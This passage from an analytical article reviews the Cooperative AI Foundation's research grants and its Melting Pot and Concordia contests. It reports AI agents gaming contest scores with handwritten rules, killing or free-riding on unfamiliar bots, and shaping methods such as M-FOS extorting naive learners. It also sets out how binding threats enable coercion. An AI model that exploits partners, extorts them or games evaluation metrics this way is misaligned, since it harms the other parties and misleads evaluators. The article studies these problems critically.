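The article defends publication by comparing it with reporting a flaw in computer security. It argues that if common learning methods are easy to exploit, developers should find out before they deploy them. It suggests that agents could learn to detect extortion and then retaliate, refuse to deal with the extorter, or report it to a trusted authority. It warns that an arms race between more sophisticated learners would favour whoever could afford the most computing power. The comparison is reasonable, but security researchers usually try to have a fix ready when they publish a flaw, and the article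 only proposed defences.

Measuring only total welfare would hide the partner's loss. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma get a combined payoff of −3.96. Replacing one with M-FOS raises the total to −2.65 but lowers the remaining naive learner's payoff from −1.98 to −2.14. For the language-model agents, the total roughly doubles, from 2 to 4.06, while the partner loses nine tenths of its payoff.

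By 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation would not fund shaping research whose risks outweighed its benefits. It looked for methods that produce high welfare if everyone adopts them, offer no gain to agents that abandon them, and are robust to agents that do not use them.

LOLA fails the second of these tests because an agent facing LOLA scores higher using M-FOS (−0.73) than using LOLA (−1.09). M-FOS does well on the first test, at least with the special training schedule, but nobody had shown that it passes the second, and the article on the foundation's blog suggests that a more advanced shaper could exploit it. On the third, the agent using M-FOS does very well but a naive partner does badly. Under the later rules, the 2022 work would therefore have needed a stronger case for its benefits, but those rules did not apply to the Oxford grant.

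Shaping also partly resembles commitment. An extorter succeeds because its partner adapts to it and it does not adapt in return, much as if it had committed to a policy. But a shaper remains free to change its policy as soon as doing so benefits it. The partner has only its past experience to rely on, and M-FOS exploited naive learners by letting them build up that experience and then changing its policy.

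### Large groups and unfamiliar partners

Barfuss studied when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. His project used public goods games, like the one in CoopEval, to model problems such as climate change. Group size matters a great deal in these games. If the common pot triples in value and everyone shares it equally, each unit contributed returns 1.5 units to its contributor in a group of two but only 0.3 in a group of ten.

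The project applies methods from the study of complex systems to reinforcement learning to study how a group affects each member's willingness to cooperate, and how that willingness affects the group. Its listed output is a paper, *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*. The approach could also help explain unwanted cooperation, such as collusion between pricing programs. It is less obviously dual-use than shaping because it is meant to predict how a group will behave rather than to give one agent power over another.

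Vinitsky's project is about how an agent can learn strangers' norms and preferences in a limited number of encounters. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the plan was to create a varied population of capable strategies for the agent to learn from. The agent would favour strategies with short descriptions, on the theory that simple conventions are easier to learn and coordinate on. For instance, "divide everything equally" is quicker to learn than a convention with a dozen exceptions.

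Vinitsky's project was to test its agents in Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players score by spending on their people's welfare instead of on armies. The tests were to measure whether an agent could form stable coalitions with unknown partners and whether exploitative strategies could take advantage of it. M-FOS exposed this vulnerability to exploitation in naive learners. The project also fits the foundation's later view that agents usually have only a few encounters to learn about each other.

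### Whether the field needed charitable money

Multi-agent learning was already a busy field when the foundation started. In November 2020, a month before the 2020 agenda appeared, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch scored research areas out of ten in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction and 4 for neglect, by which he meant a lack of adequate technical progress. He expected the neglect score to fall to 0 by 2030. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", but they imply that a charity could have left the field to others.

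Researchers could get money for shaping from several sources, and they were arriving at similar ideas independently. Foerster and colleagues developed LOLA with help from OpenAI, where several of them worked, and with money from the European Research Council, the US National Institutes of Health and a scholarship funded by DeepMind. A British research council supported Garcia Segura's work on language models. Khan and colleagues note that another team published a simplified relative, the Good Shepherd, at about the same time as M-FOS.

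Critch scored the whole field of multi-agent learning, while the foundation was interested in the part that deals with mixed motives. Foerster and colleagues complained in 2017 that most work on deep multi-agent learning involved either pure teamwork or pure conflict, and Lu and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2022. Dafoe and colleagues had found a similar bias by counting citations. These researchers had an interest in calling their own subject neglected, but five years is a long time for such a gap to last in a fast-moving field.

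Even if mixed-motive learning was neglected, the grants may have made little difference to it. The foundation said that the Oxford grant helped Foerster's laboratory "to scale faster", which is a weaker claim than saying the work depended on the grant. Khan already had funding for his doctorate, so his £10,000 grant could only have added to it, though little money was at risk of being wasted. There is less evidence either way about Barfuss and Vinitsky. Barfuss's question seems less likely to attract a commercial laboratory, because its answer would not directly improve any product.

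Because shaping is dual-use, this dispute is harder to settle in the foundation's favour. If others would soon have developed M-FOS anyway, the Oxford grant did little harm but added little beyond an earlier warning. If not, the foundation deserves more credit for the discovery and bears more responsibility for a method that extorts weaker learners. The case for charitable funding was stronger for work that developers of new algorithms tend to neglect, such as Khan's discovery that a standard test was faulty, or Vinitsky's plan to measure how well an agent resists exploitation.

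## The Melting Pot and Concordia contests

The Cooperative AI Foundation had wanted better measures of cooperation since its first website, and in 2023 and 2024 it tried to develop them through contests at NeurIPS. Researchers submitted AI agents, and the organisers tested them with unfamiliar partners. In 2023 the agents played simple video games, and in 2024 they were built on a language model. Foundation staff helped organise both contests and co-wrote the results papers, so the contests show more directly than most grants what the foundation meant by cooperation.

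Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. But an agent can achieve its goals without promoting anyone else's welfare. Both contests scored agents on how well they did for themselves, and the organisers tried to choose situations in which doing well would involve cooperating.

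### How Melting Pot produces a score

Melting Pot is a collection of small two-dimensional game worlds for testing groups of agents. The 2023 contest used four of them:

| World | Players | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect tokens for cooperation or defection, then meet in pairs |
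| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if one colour dominates, though players prefer different colours |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls for reward, break into other rooms and remove rivals from the game |

Each team submitted a "focal population" of agents for each world. The teams could practise in the worlds as much as they liked, but in the final tests their agents also met a "background population" of unfamiliar bots. The organisers had trained these bots to carry out simple behaviours and had written scripts to switch between those behaviours. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only while other players are cleaning it.

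A test scenario combines a world with a particular set of bots. The team's agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots, and the minority in "visitor" scenarios, where they have to fit in with the bots' conventions.

The organisers averaged the rewards of a team's own agents, leaving out the strangers' rewards. They then rescaled this average so that the worst baseline agent from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) would score 0 and the best would score 1. If the worst baseline earned 10 and the best earned 30, a team whose agents averaged 35 would score 1.25.

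Results from the first version of the suite show that testing an agent only with copies of itself can make it look far better than it is. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports that, in a world where agents harvest a shared crop, one type of agent trained to maximise the group's reward earned 51.2 with its own kind but only 16.4 and 5.5 in two scenarios with strangers. A selfish version of the same agent earned about 16 in all three cases.

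### The 2023 contest

The foundation gave $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the contest. The foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for a $10,000 prize pool. The organisers also offered up to $50,000 worth of computing to groups that were underrepresented or lacked computing resources. Trivedi and colleagues count fewer teams, with 73 in the first phase and 23 in the last.

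For the final ranking, the organisers ran the agents through 51 new scenarios, most of them 80 times. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best baseline. The winning team, however, wrote a separate set of rules for each world and refined them by watching what raised the score, rather than training its agents to cooperate.

Worse, teams that scored well often left the strangers with low rewards. In one recording from Territory: Rooms, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and shared the territory. This did not reduce their score, because the stranger's reward did not count toward it. The harm might not have shown up in a measure of total welfare either.

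The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how a team called Marlshmallows, whose entry matches the description of the winner, got its agents to recognise strangers in Territory: Rooms. At the start, each agent turned and fired a beam in a fixed pattern. The agents treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a stranger, and later tried to attack strangers within reach. This was a crude form of verification that any bot could have passed by copying the pattern.

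In Clean Up, some agents took advantage of bots that clean when others do. They lined up to identify their teammates, started cleaning so the bot would join in, and then left the bot to work while they ate the apples.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged these failures. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, and had not anticipated handwritten rules. They also found that the top two teams placed so high because they did well in a few worlds, despite doing badly in others. In hindsight, the researchers would have ranked teams separately in each world and used several measures of welfare, including the effect on the background population.

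On its page about the 2023 event, *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed building "consensus on metrics for cooperation" among its aims, but the contest was useful mainly because it exposed the weaknesses of one such metric.

### What the winners were good at

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, suggests that the problem was wider than one team's rules. It used the contest results to estimate each entry's skill at different kinds of cooperation. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. The analysis kept seven of these labels and scored each entry separately on each ability, along with a "base chance" of doing well when an ability is not required.

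An entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each label. The number is the entry's ability if the label applies and its base chance if it doesn't. In a scenario that requires only reciprocity, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44. An entry with a base chance of 0.85 and a reciprocity of 0.9 has an expected score of about 0.34, so the less reciprocal entry is expected to win.

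Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real results. The highest-scoring entries had high base chances, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The top teams therefore seem to have gained much of their advantage where cooperation mattered least.

The estimates are rough because the labels overlapped. "Teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to exactly the same scenarios, so nobody could tell from the results which of the two an entry was good at. Neither commitment nor verification was among the seven labels in the analysis.

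### One scenario worked through

According to the foundation's description of the grant, the scenarios tested "enforcement/commitment" as well as coordination and bargaining. One of the practice scenarios can be used to check this description. In it, a team's agents visit a population of "hair-trigger" bots in the prisoner's dilemma world. Each bot cooperates until another player defects against it, and then defects in every later encounter.

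Suppose the visitor meets each bot four times, and each bot reacts only to how it has been treated itself. The payoffs are those of the data-sharing game (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other). The table shows what the visitor earns from one bot and, for comparison, from two other kinds of partner.

| Visitor's rule | Hair-trigger bot | Bot that always cooperates | Bot that always defects |
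|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Always defect | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Cooperate until the partner defects | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Best possible play against this partner | 14 | 20 | 4 |

Hair-trigger bots do reward cooperation, but they do all the enforcing, so the visitor does not need to punish anyone. It also cannot bind itself, since the contest allowed no communication except through moves in the game. It needs only to recognise that these partners retaliate, or to always cooperate. If it knows which encounter is the last, it can earn 14 by cooperating three times and then defecting.

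In another practice scenario, the agent visited bots that always cooperate, and it could earn the most by exploiting them every time. Trivedi and colleagues had restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, but that restriction still allows scenarios in which it can achieve more by harming others.

Resident scenarios penalise indiscriminate defection, but they do not require commitment either. Suppose seven agents from one team host a bot that always defects, and every pair meets four times. If the seven cooperate with one another and defect against the bot from the start, each earns 6 × 12 = 72 from its teammates and 4 from the bot. If they defect against everybody, each earns only 28. The teammates do not need promises or contracts to cooperate, because the same people designed all seven.

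The highest-scoring policy is therefore to cooperate with teammates and treat strangers in whatever way raises the score most. One of the top six teams wrote that the ideal strategy in this world was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the others. It could not find a reliable way to tell the two groups apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

### Concordia and the language-model contest

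The 2024 contest replaced the game worlds with written scenes. It used Concordia, a Google DeepMind library in which language models play characters, much as people do in a tabletop role-playing game. An agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. Another language-model program, the game master, determines the result, describes what each character observes and calculates the scores.

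Because agents can attempt anything they can put into words, the scenes are much less restricted than Melting Pot. The organisers used five:

| Scene | The characters' problem | Abilities the designers expected it to require |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
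| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub despite different tastes and unexpected closures | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information and social networks |
| Haggling | Agree on the price of fruit over several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Strike for higher wages, or keep working for today's pay | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
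| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so that teams with more money could not use a better one. Teams wrote the code around it, which could give an agent a memory, do its arithmetic or guide its reasoning. The teams did not know which characters or scenes their agents would face in the final tests. The organisers again used resident and visitor scenarios.

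*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) states that an agent should do well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. This was a stricter standard than Melting Pot's. But the organisers still scored each agent on its own rewards, and did not add the separate measure of harm to strangers that Trivedi and colleagues had suggested. They also included some uncooperative partners in the final tests to see whether agents could avoid being exploited.

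The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submissions, and 25 teams entered final agents. The foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored it, but the foundation's grants list from December 2024 has no separate entry for it.

### What the language-model agents could and could not do

The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

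Those estimates depend on labels that the designers chose in advance, and the labels vary little across scenes. Four of the five scenes required persuasion. Haggling was the exception, so the apparent effect of persuasion may partly reflect something else about Haggling.

Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline. This is awkward for a funder that wants differential progress, because an agent that can persuade its fellow workers to join a strike that benefits them all may also be able to persuade them to accept a bad deal. The agent's own reward does not show which it has done.

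The final ranking depended heavily on the choice of partners. After the first round, the organisers had the five best entries and the baseline play one another. They ranked agents mainly by Elo rating, a system used in chess in which a bigger gap means a more predictable winner. The entry that came first in the opening round, with a rating of 1588, finished last in the final with 1433, below the baseline. The eventual winner had come fourth in the opening round, with 1564. Under the usual Elo formula, that 24-point gap means the leader would beat the eventual winner only about 53% of the time, so part of the reversal may be noise.

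The organisers also used a language model to describe the agents' behaviour. In one haggling scene, a merchant claimed to have paid two coins for each apple, then offered to sell them for one and a half, and later for one and a quarter. Unless she was lying about what she paid, she was losing money on every apple. The generated description praised her adaptability and the "pragmatic agreement" that followed. A pleasant negotiating style does not, then, show that an agent has found a good deal for both sides, or even for itself.

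Smith and colleagues acknowledge that several teams did much better in the practice scenes than in the final tests, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to those scenes. The final tests had only 14 new scenarios, and the model, Gemma 2 9B, sometimes failed to produce relevant text. It was also a small model, chosen partly for its price, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do.

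The contest brought people into the field. Its participants included Emanuel Tewolde and Marta Emili Garcia Segura, who later led the papers on CoopEval and on opponent shaping in language models.

Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of the Concordia library in 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the release on 21 August. This was a software update, not a new competition. The foundation's blog lists no later contest up to September 2026.

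### Promises that nobody could bind or check

Concordia came closer than Melting Pot to testing commitment because its agents could talk. They could promise to join a strike or defend a neighbouring village. Smith and colleagues list promise-keeping, reputation and sanctioning among the things the scenes test. In State Formation, a character has to negotiate an agreement and then carry it out.

The designers did not give agents a standard way to make a promise binding, or to check whether another character was bound by one. No label covered commitment or verification, so the results cannot show how well agents handled either. The nearest label was discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is related to enforcement. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging such behaviour.

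The organisers could have tested commitment by running the strike scene in two versions, one where workers can only say they will strike and one where they can also sign a pledge that binds them if enough colleagues sign. Any difference in the results would show what the ability to commit adds. CoopEval later made this type of comparison with contracts and mediators. The contests instead used the same rules for every agent and varied the partners, which is the right design for testing how well agents adapt to strangers.

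Both contests were explicitly meant to test generalisation. Trivedi and colleagues describe Melting Pot as a test of generalisation to new social partners, and Smith and colleagues put "generalization" in the title of their Concordia paper. Mediation hardly featured. In State Formation, an agent may have to reconcile the interests of several groups, but the elders negotiate for their own villages, not as neutral third parties.

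Both contests therefore mostly measured how well agents adapted to new partners, with enforcement as a smaller part of some scenarios. They fit the foundation's early wish for metrics better than they fit the three aims. They are also an odd match for its later priorities, since both relied on first encounters between unfamiliar agents, and by 2025 the foundation saw little need for research on zero-shot coordination.

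### When ranking rewards spite

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (July 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, one of the theorists from Conitzer's laboratory, described a problem with contests that choosing better scenarios does not solve. If entrants play one another and the prize depends on rank, an entrant can benefit from harming its rivals even when it gains no points by doing so.

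Suppose four entrants each play the other three once, and both players earn 3 points in every match. They all finish with 9. If one entrant adds a move that lowers its opponent's score by 2 points and its own by half a point in each match, that entrant finishes with 7.5 and the others with 7, so it wins the contest with a lower score than before. If all four entrants use the move, each finishes with 1.5.

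The problem usually shrinks as more people enter. With six entrants, the spiteful one would finish with 12.5 and its rivals with 13, because it now loses points on five attacks while each rival suffers only one. But if it could recognise its closest rival and attack only that one, it might still come out ahead. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, and that more complex games may offer many.

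His main remedy is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own, so hurting an opponent no longer improves its rank. In the example with four entrants, the spiteful one would play two matches and finish with 5, while the other member of its group would finish with 6.

The disadvantage is that each entrant faces about half as many opponents (20 instead of 39 in a contest with 40 entrants), so its score measures its ability less reliably. There are also two winners, who have played different opponents. Outsiders might combine the two rankings or run their own tournament with the published agents, which would bring back the reward for spite. Organisers could discourage this by publishing only the order of finish. But then nobody could tell a narrow defeat from a heavy one, and entrants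 might take bigger gambles because a close second place would earn less credit.

Another approach is to pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn. This removes the motive for spite without dividing the field, but Oesterheld considers it impractical because the organisers would be paying people simply for entering and could not control how much prestige the winner received.

This flaw does not explain what went wrong in Melting Pot, where teams never played one another and their agents attacked bots that were not competing for the prize. The final round of Concordia was more exposed to it, because only five entries and a baseline played one another for rank. There is no evidence that any finalist behaved spitefully, and each first had to do well with the organisers' own characters. Dividing the five finalists into two groups would have left each finalist with only two or three rivals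 to play.

Oesterheld's remedy also does not discourage exploitation. An agent that gains 5 by cheating a trusting partner still gains 5 if the partner is in the other group. To do so, organisers would have to count the partner's reward as well, as Trivedi and colleagues concluded after the 2023 contest.

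## Grants on commitment, intention and coercion

Neither contest gave agents a way to make a binding promise. Three of the foundation's smaller grants came closer to addressing this. Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard received $140,000 to study agents that commit to a strategy before others choose theirs. Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 to define intention and find ways to make agents signal their intentions reliably. Sophia Hatz received an early-career grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. The three grants total about $330,000, less than the foundation gave Conitzer's laboratory.

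### The advantage of moving first

Game theorists call an agent that commits first a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader picks a strategy *x*, and the follower answers with *y*(*x*), the reply that gives the follower its highest payoff. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks the *x* that maximises its own payoff, given that the follower will answer with *y*(*x*).

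*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together. The leader prefers restaurant A and the follower prefers restaurant B. Eating together is worth 2 to whoever gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. If they choose at the same time, meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and they may end up apart. If the leader commits to A first, the follower gets 1 by going there and 0 by going to B, so the follower goes to A and the leader gets 2. The leader therefore commits to A, since committing to B would yield only 1.

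Committing to a single move does not help in the data-sharing game. But if the game repeats, the leader can commit to tit-for-tat, and the follower then does best by cooperating, at least until a known last round.

A leader that learns by trial and error may never find such a strategy. Tit-for-tat works because the leader would retaliate after a defection. A follower that immediately plays its best reply doesn't defect, so the leader gets no feedback on its plan to retaliate. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that in some games, two standard kinds of reinforcement learning cannot find the leader's best strategy against such a follower. In the game they construct for the proof, the leader's occasional random experiments only push it further in the wrong direction.

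Their solution is to have the follower question the leader first. Each training episode has two parts:

1. The follower asks what the leader would do in various situations, such as after a defection. The leader earns no reward for its answers.
2. The follower works out its best reply, and the two play the real game for reward.

The answers are now part of the leader's experience, so it can learn that planning to retaliate makes the game go better for it. To save time, Gerstgrasser and Parkes train the follower in advance against a different random leader in every episode. The follower can then respond well to a new leader as soon as it has that leader's answers.

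They tested the method on 12 two-player games, each repeated for ten rounds. Their leaders reached or nearly reached the best possible payoff after about 50,000 steps of play. An earlier method took at least 500,000 steps when it succeeded, and on most of the harder games it was still far from the best payoff after two million. The Good Shepherd, the relative of M-FOS mentioned earlier, reported similar payoffs after 1.28 billion steps but gave only the final result, so its method may have reached them much sooner.

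The researchers also tried a version of the video game Space Invaders in which one player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other. Shooting an alien is worth 0.1 to the seller and 1 to the buyer, so the total reward is highest if the seller sells every bullet. If the seller leads, it charges almost as much as a bullet is worth to the buyer. If the buyer leads, it refuses to pay much more than a bullet is worth to the seller. The method learned both outcomes, and in each the players trade but the leader takes most of the gain.

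A Stackelberg leader has to do well however much the follower adapts, whereas in opponent shaping M-FOS profited from partners that learned slowly. But the follower has to be able to rely on the leader's answers about how it will act. Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that learning could fail if the leader had access to a step counter, because the leader could then act differently in play from how it had answered. A programmer can remove the counter in a simulation. If the two agents belong to different companies, though, the follower's company has to verify that the leader will act as it answered, which is a problem that program equilibrium also leaves open.

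The June 2023 version of the paper acknowledges a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation, but the foundation lists the project under 2024. Earlier funding may have supported the paper, or the listed grant may have continued work already under way.

### A promise and a threat from the same device

A Stackelberg leader looks for whatever commitment pays best, which may be a threat. Suppose firms A and B each expect a profit of 4. Firm B's agent decides whether to pay firm A 2. Firm A's agent then has three options:

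- help firm B, which costs firm A 1 and gains firm B 4;
- leave firm B alone;
- sabotage firm B, which costs firm A 1 and firm B 4.

Without commitment, firm A's agent leaves firm B alone whatever happens, because both of its other options would reduce firm A's profit. Firm B's agent therefore has no reason to pay. Suppose instead that firm A's agent can publish a rule it cannot break. The table shows the profits, with firm A's first.

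| Firm A's rule | If firm B pays | If firm B refuses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | Firm B refuses: 4, 4 |
| Promise: help if paid, otherwise leave alone | 5, 6 | 4, 4 | Firm B pays: 5, 6 |
| Threat: leave alone if paid, otherwise sabotage | 6, 2 | 3, 0 | Firm B pays: 6, 2 |

The same device can secure both the fair deal and the extortion, and a selfish leader prefers extortion because it earns 6 instead of 5. The difference arises because keeping a successful promise costs firm A 1, while a successful threat never has to be carried out. Letting firm A set the price does not change this preference, since it could charge up to 4 under either rule and would earn 7 from the promise and 8 from the threat.

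The result changes if the leader wants the highest total profit, as a well-meaning designer of a marketplace might, because the promise produces a total of 11 and the threat only 8. In describing the Harvard grant, the foundation said that the leader could either design the game or take part in it as an agent. Research on leaders who design the game is much easier to defend as differential progress.

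Hatz's project deals directly with this problem. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, it aims to develop practical ways to measure the capabilities behind coercion and to model the risks at different levels of capability. These capabilities include making commitments more credible, which the foundation already considered dual-use. Hatz works in a department of peace and conflict research and leads a working group on international AI governance, whereas most of the foundation's grantees work in computer science.

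The foundation's announcement does not name particular tests, but the example suggests that a good one would have to measure more than credibility. Firm A's agent binds itself equally firmly in the promise and the threat, so a test of credibility alone would give both the same score. A good test would also have to record what the agent binds itself to do, and whether its partner ends up with more or less than the 4 it would have had without any commitment. If the test lets the agent choose between the two rules, it measures propensity as well as capability.

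To extort money, an agent must also convince its target that it will hold back once paid. If firm A's agent would sabotage firm B even after receiving the money, firm B would end up with −2 by paying and 0 by refusing, so it would refuse. Better methods for agents to show that they will keep their word could therefore make extortion easier, even if nobody designed those methods for making threats.

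### Which restrictions might separate the two

Dafoe and colleagues suggested allowing only commitments that both parties have agreed to. Firm B's agent would then accept the promise, because it gets 6 instead of 4, and veto the threat, because it would get 2.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) develops this idea for reinforcement learning agents. One agent proposes a contract, a rule for transferring reward between agents depending on what happens, and any other agent can veto it. After accepting, agents can still take any action, but the contract changes their rewards. The paper's example has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma used to test LOLA, and the contract transfers 1.5 units of reward from a defector to the other player. As with the contracts in CoopEval, cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players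 accept because each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium that does not rely on empty threats produces the highest possible total reward. This result is stronger than CoopEval's, where players can still end up in mutual defection by all rejecting the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents act rationally at every stage, including when they vote.

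They also trained agents in several simulated worlds, including a version of Clean Up in which one agent can pay another to clean the river. In the more complex worlds, their training method came close to, or beat, a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward.

A contract that everyone accepts can still divide the gain unfairly. In the proof, the proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept and keeps the entire gain. In the two-firm example, firm A would charge 4 for its help and earn 7, leaving firm B with the same 4 as before. Still, firm B does no worse than it would have without a contract, which the threat does not guarantee.

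That protection disappears if firm A's agent can bind itself outside the contract system. It could commit to sabotaging firm B unless B signs, and B would accept any contract that left it with more than 0. The consent requirement therefore has to cover every way an agent can bind itself.

Another restriction would forbid an agent from committing to anything that leaves its partner worse off than if the agent did nothing. This would allow firm A's promise and rule out its threat. But if firm A has been helping firm B for free, a commitment to stop unless firm B pays could be a threat or an ordinary offer, depending on how "doing nothing" is defined. The rule would also prohibit fines for cheating unless it made an exception for penalties both sides had agreed to in advance.

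Firm B could also protect itself by committing first never to pay. Firm A would then get 3 by carrying out its threat and 4 by leaving firm B alone, so it would have no reason to make the threat. But if each firm rushes to commit before seeing what the other has done, firm A may end up sabotaging a partner that cannot give in, leaving firm A with a profit of 3 and firm B with 0. On its page *Cooperative AI*, the training programme MATS describes research on this "commitment races" problem, in which very advanced AI systems may make catastrophic, irreversible decisions because they are competing with one another. Giving victims better commitment devices may therefore reduce extortion but make conflict more destructive when it occurs.

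### What it means for an agent to intend something

Agents that cannot make binding commitments can still tell others what they intend to do. The foundation wanted Halpern's project to produce a useful definition of intent, including collective intent.

Halpern already had a definition for individuals. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted without being able to affect it. To make this precise, let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a*. Let EU(*a*′, *S*) be the expected utility of an alternative action *a*′ if the outcomes in a set *S* were fixed at whatever *a* would have made them. An agent that does *a* intends to affect the outcomes in *S* if two conditions hold:

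- EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, *S*) for at least one alternative *a*′, so the agent no longer needs to do *a* once it has those outcomes.
- No smaller part of *S* would be enough to make this true.

The definition considers outcomes together because an agent may have several motives that are each sufficient. In Halpern's example, a man plants a bomb at a lunch table. Suppose each of two deaths is worth 50 to him and the risk of prison subtracts 20 on average, so planting the bomb is worth 80. If one victim were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, and he would still plant the bomb. Considering each death separately would therefore suggest that he intends neither. If both victims were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not plant the bomb, so he intends both deaths.

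The choice of alternatives also matters. Suppose a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, but if the other programme is considered too, he seems to intend only the schools, because he would switch programmes if somebody else guaranteed the five schools. Halpern considers this the wrong answer and lets the modeller choose which alternatives to compare. An AI developer with the same freedom could choose the comparison that makes its agent's intentions look best.

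This definition does not distinguish firm A's promise from its threat. Adopting the promise earns firm A 5 and adopting the threat earns it 6. If firm B were going to pay anyway, firm A would earn 6 by adopting no rule, so neither rule would earn it more. In both cases firm A's agent intends only to affect the payment, and the help or harm to firm B is a means to that end. Knowing an agent's intentions may help a partner predict its behavior, but the partner still has to look at the consequences to detect coercion.

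Other researchers have continued to work on the definition of intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) extends Halpern's counterfactual account to cover harm that someone foresees as almost certain but does not want. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases its definition on an agent's beliefs about cause and effect, and distinguishes desired effects from accidental side effects.

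### Acting together and signalling reliably

In 2018, Halpern considered groups only when discussing blame. If every fisherman in a village expects the others to overfish, none can save the stock by holding back, so each has little individual blame when it collapses. The group is almost fully to blame, because the fishermen together could have prevented the collapse. How to divide that blame remained an open question.

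In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show that to act together, members of a group need common belief only at the moments when they act. Common belief means that everyone believes the others will do their part, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Many researchers had thought that acting together required common belief without this limit on timing. Friedenberg and Halpern call their version "action-stamped" common belief and prove that a group has it exactly when each member, whenever it acts for the group, believes that everyone will do their part at the right time.

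For example, rescuers enter a collapsed building and secure the roof in a way that makes it riskier for them to leave. They expect a robot to arrive within three hours and remove the roof, but it arrives after nearly eight. By then the robot has to consider that the rescuers may have given up on it. If its software requires common belief, it will not start, and everyone inside will have to wait a week for heavier machinery. If the software requires only that each party had the right beliefs when it acted, the robot can start.

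The paper also casts doubt on the foundation's description of collective intent as a prerequisite for agents to cooperate towards a joint objective. Friedenberg and Halpern accept a counterexample by the philosopher Olle Blomberg, in which people act together even though one wrongly believes that the others do not share his purpose. He needs only to expect that they will do what is necessary. Designers of cooperative agents may therefore find reliable predictions of behaviour more useful than a shared intention.

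In their 2023 paper, Friedenberg and Halpern credit American military research agencies and the Algorand Foundation, so the paper is better seen as background to the grant than as a result of it. They returned to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (Halpern and Friedenberg, 2025), presented at a conference on AI and law in June 2025. Its topic and date fit the grant.

The grant also covered ways for agents to reward or punish one another based on how reliable their signals are. This is harder than punishing broken promises, because an honest agent may change its plans. If others punish every change, agents will either stop announcing their intentions or treat each announcement as binding.

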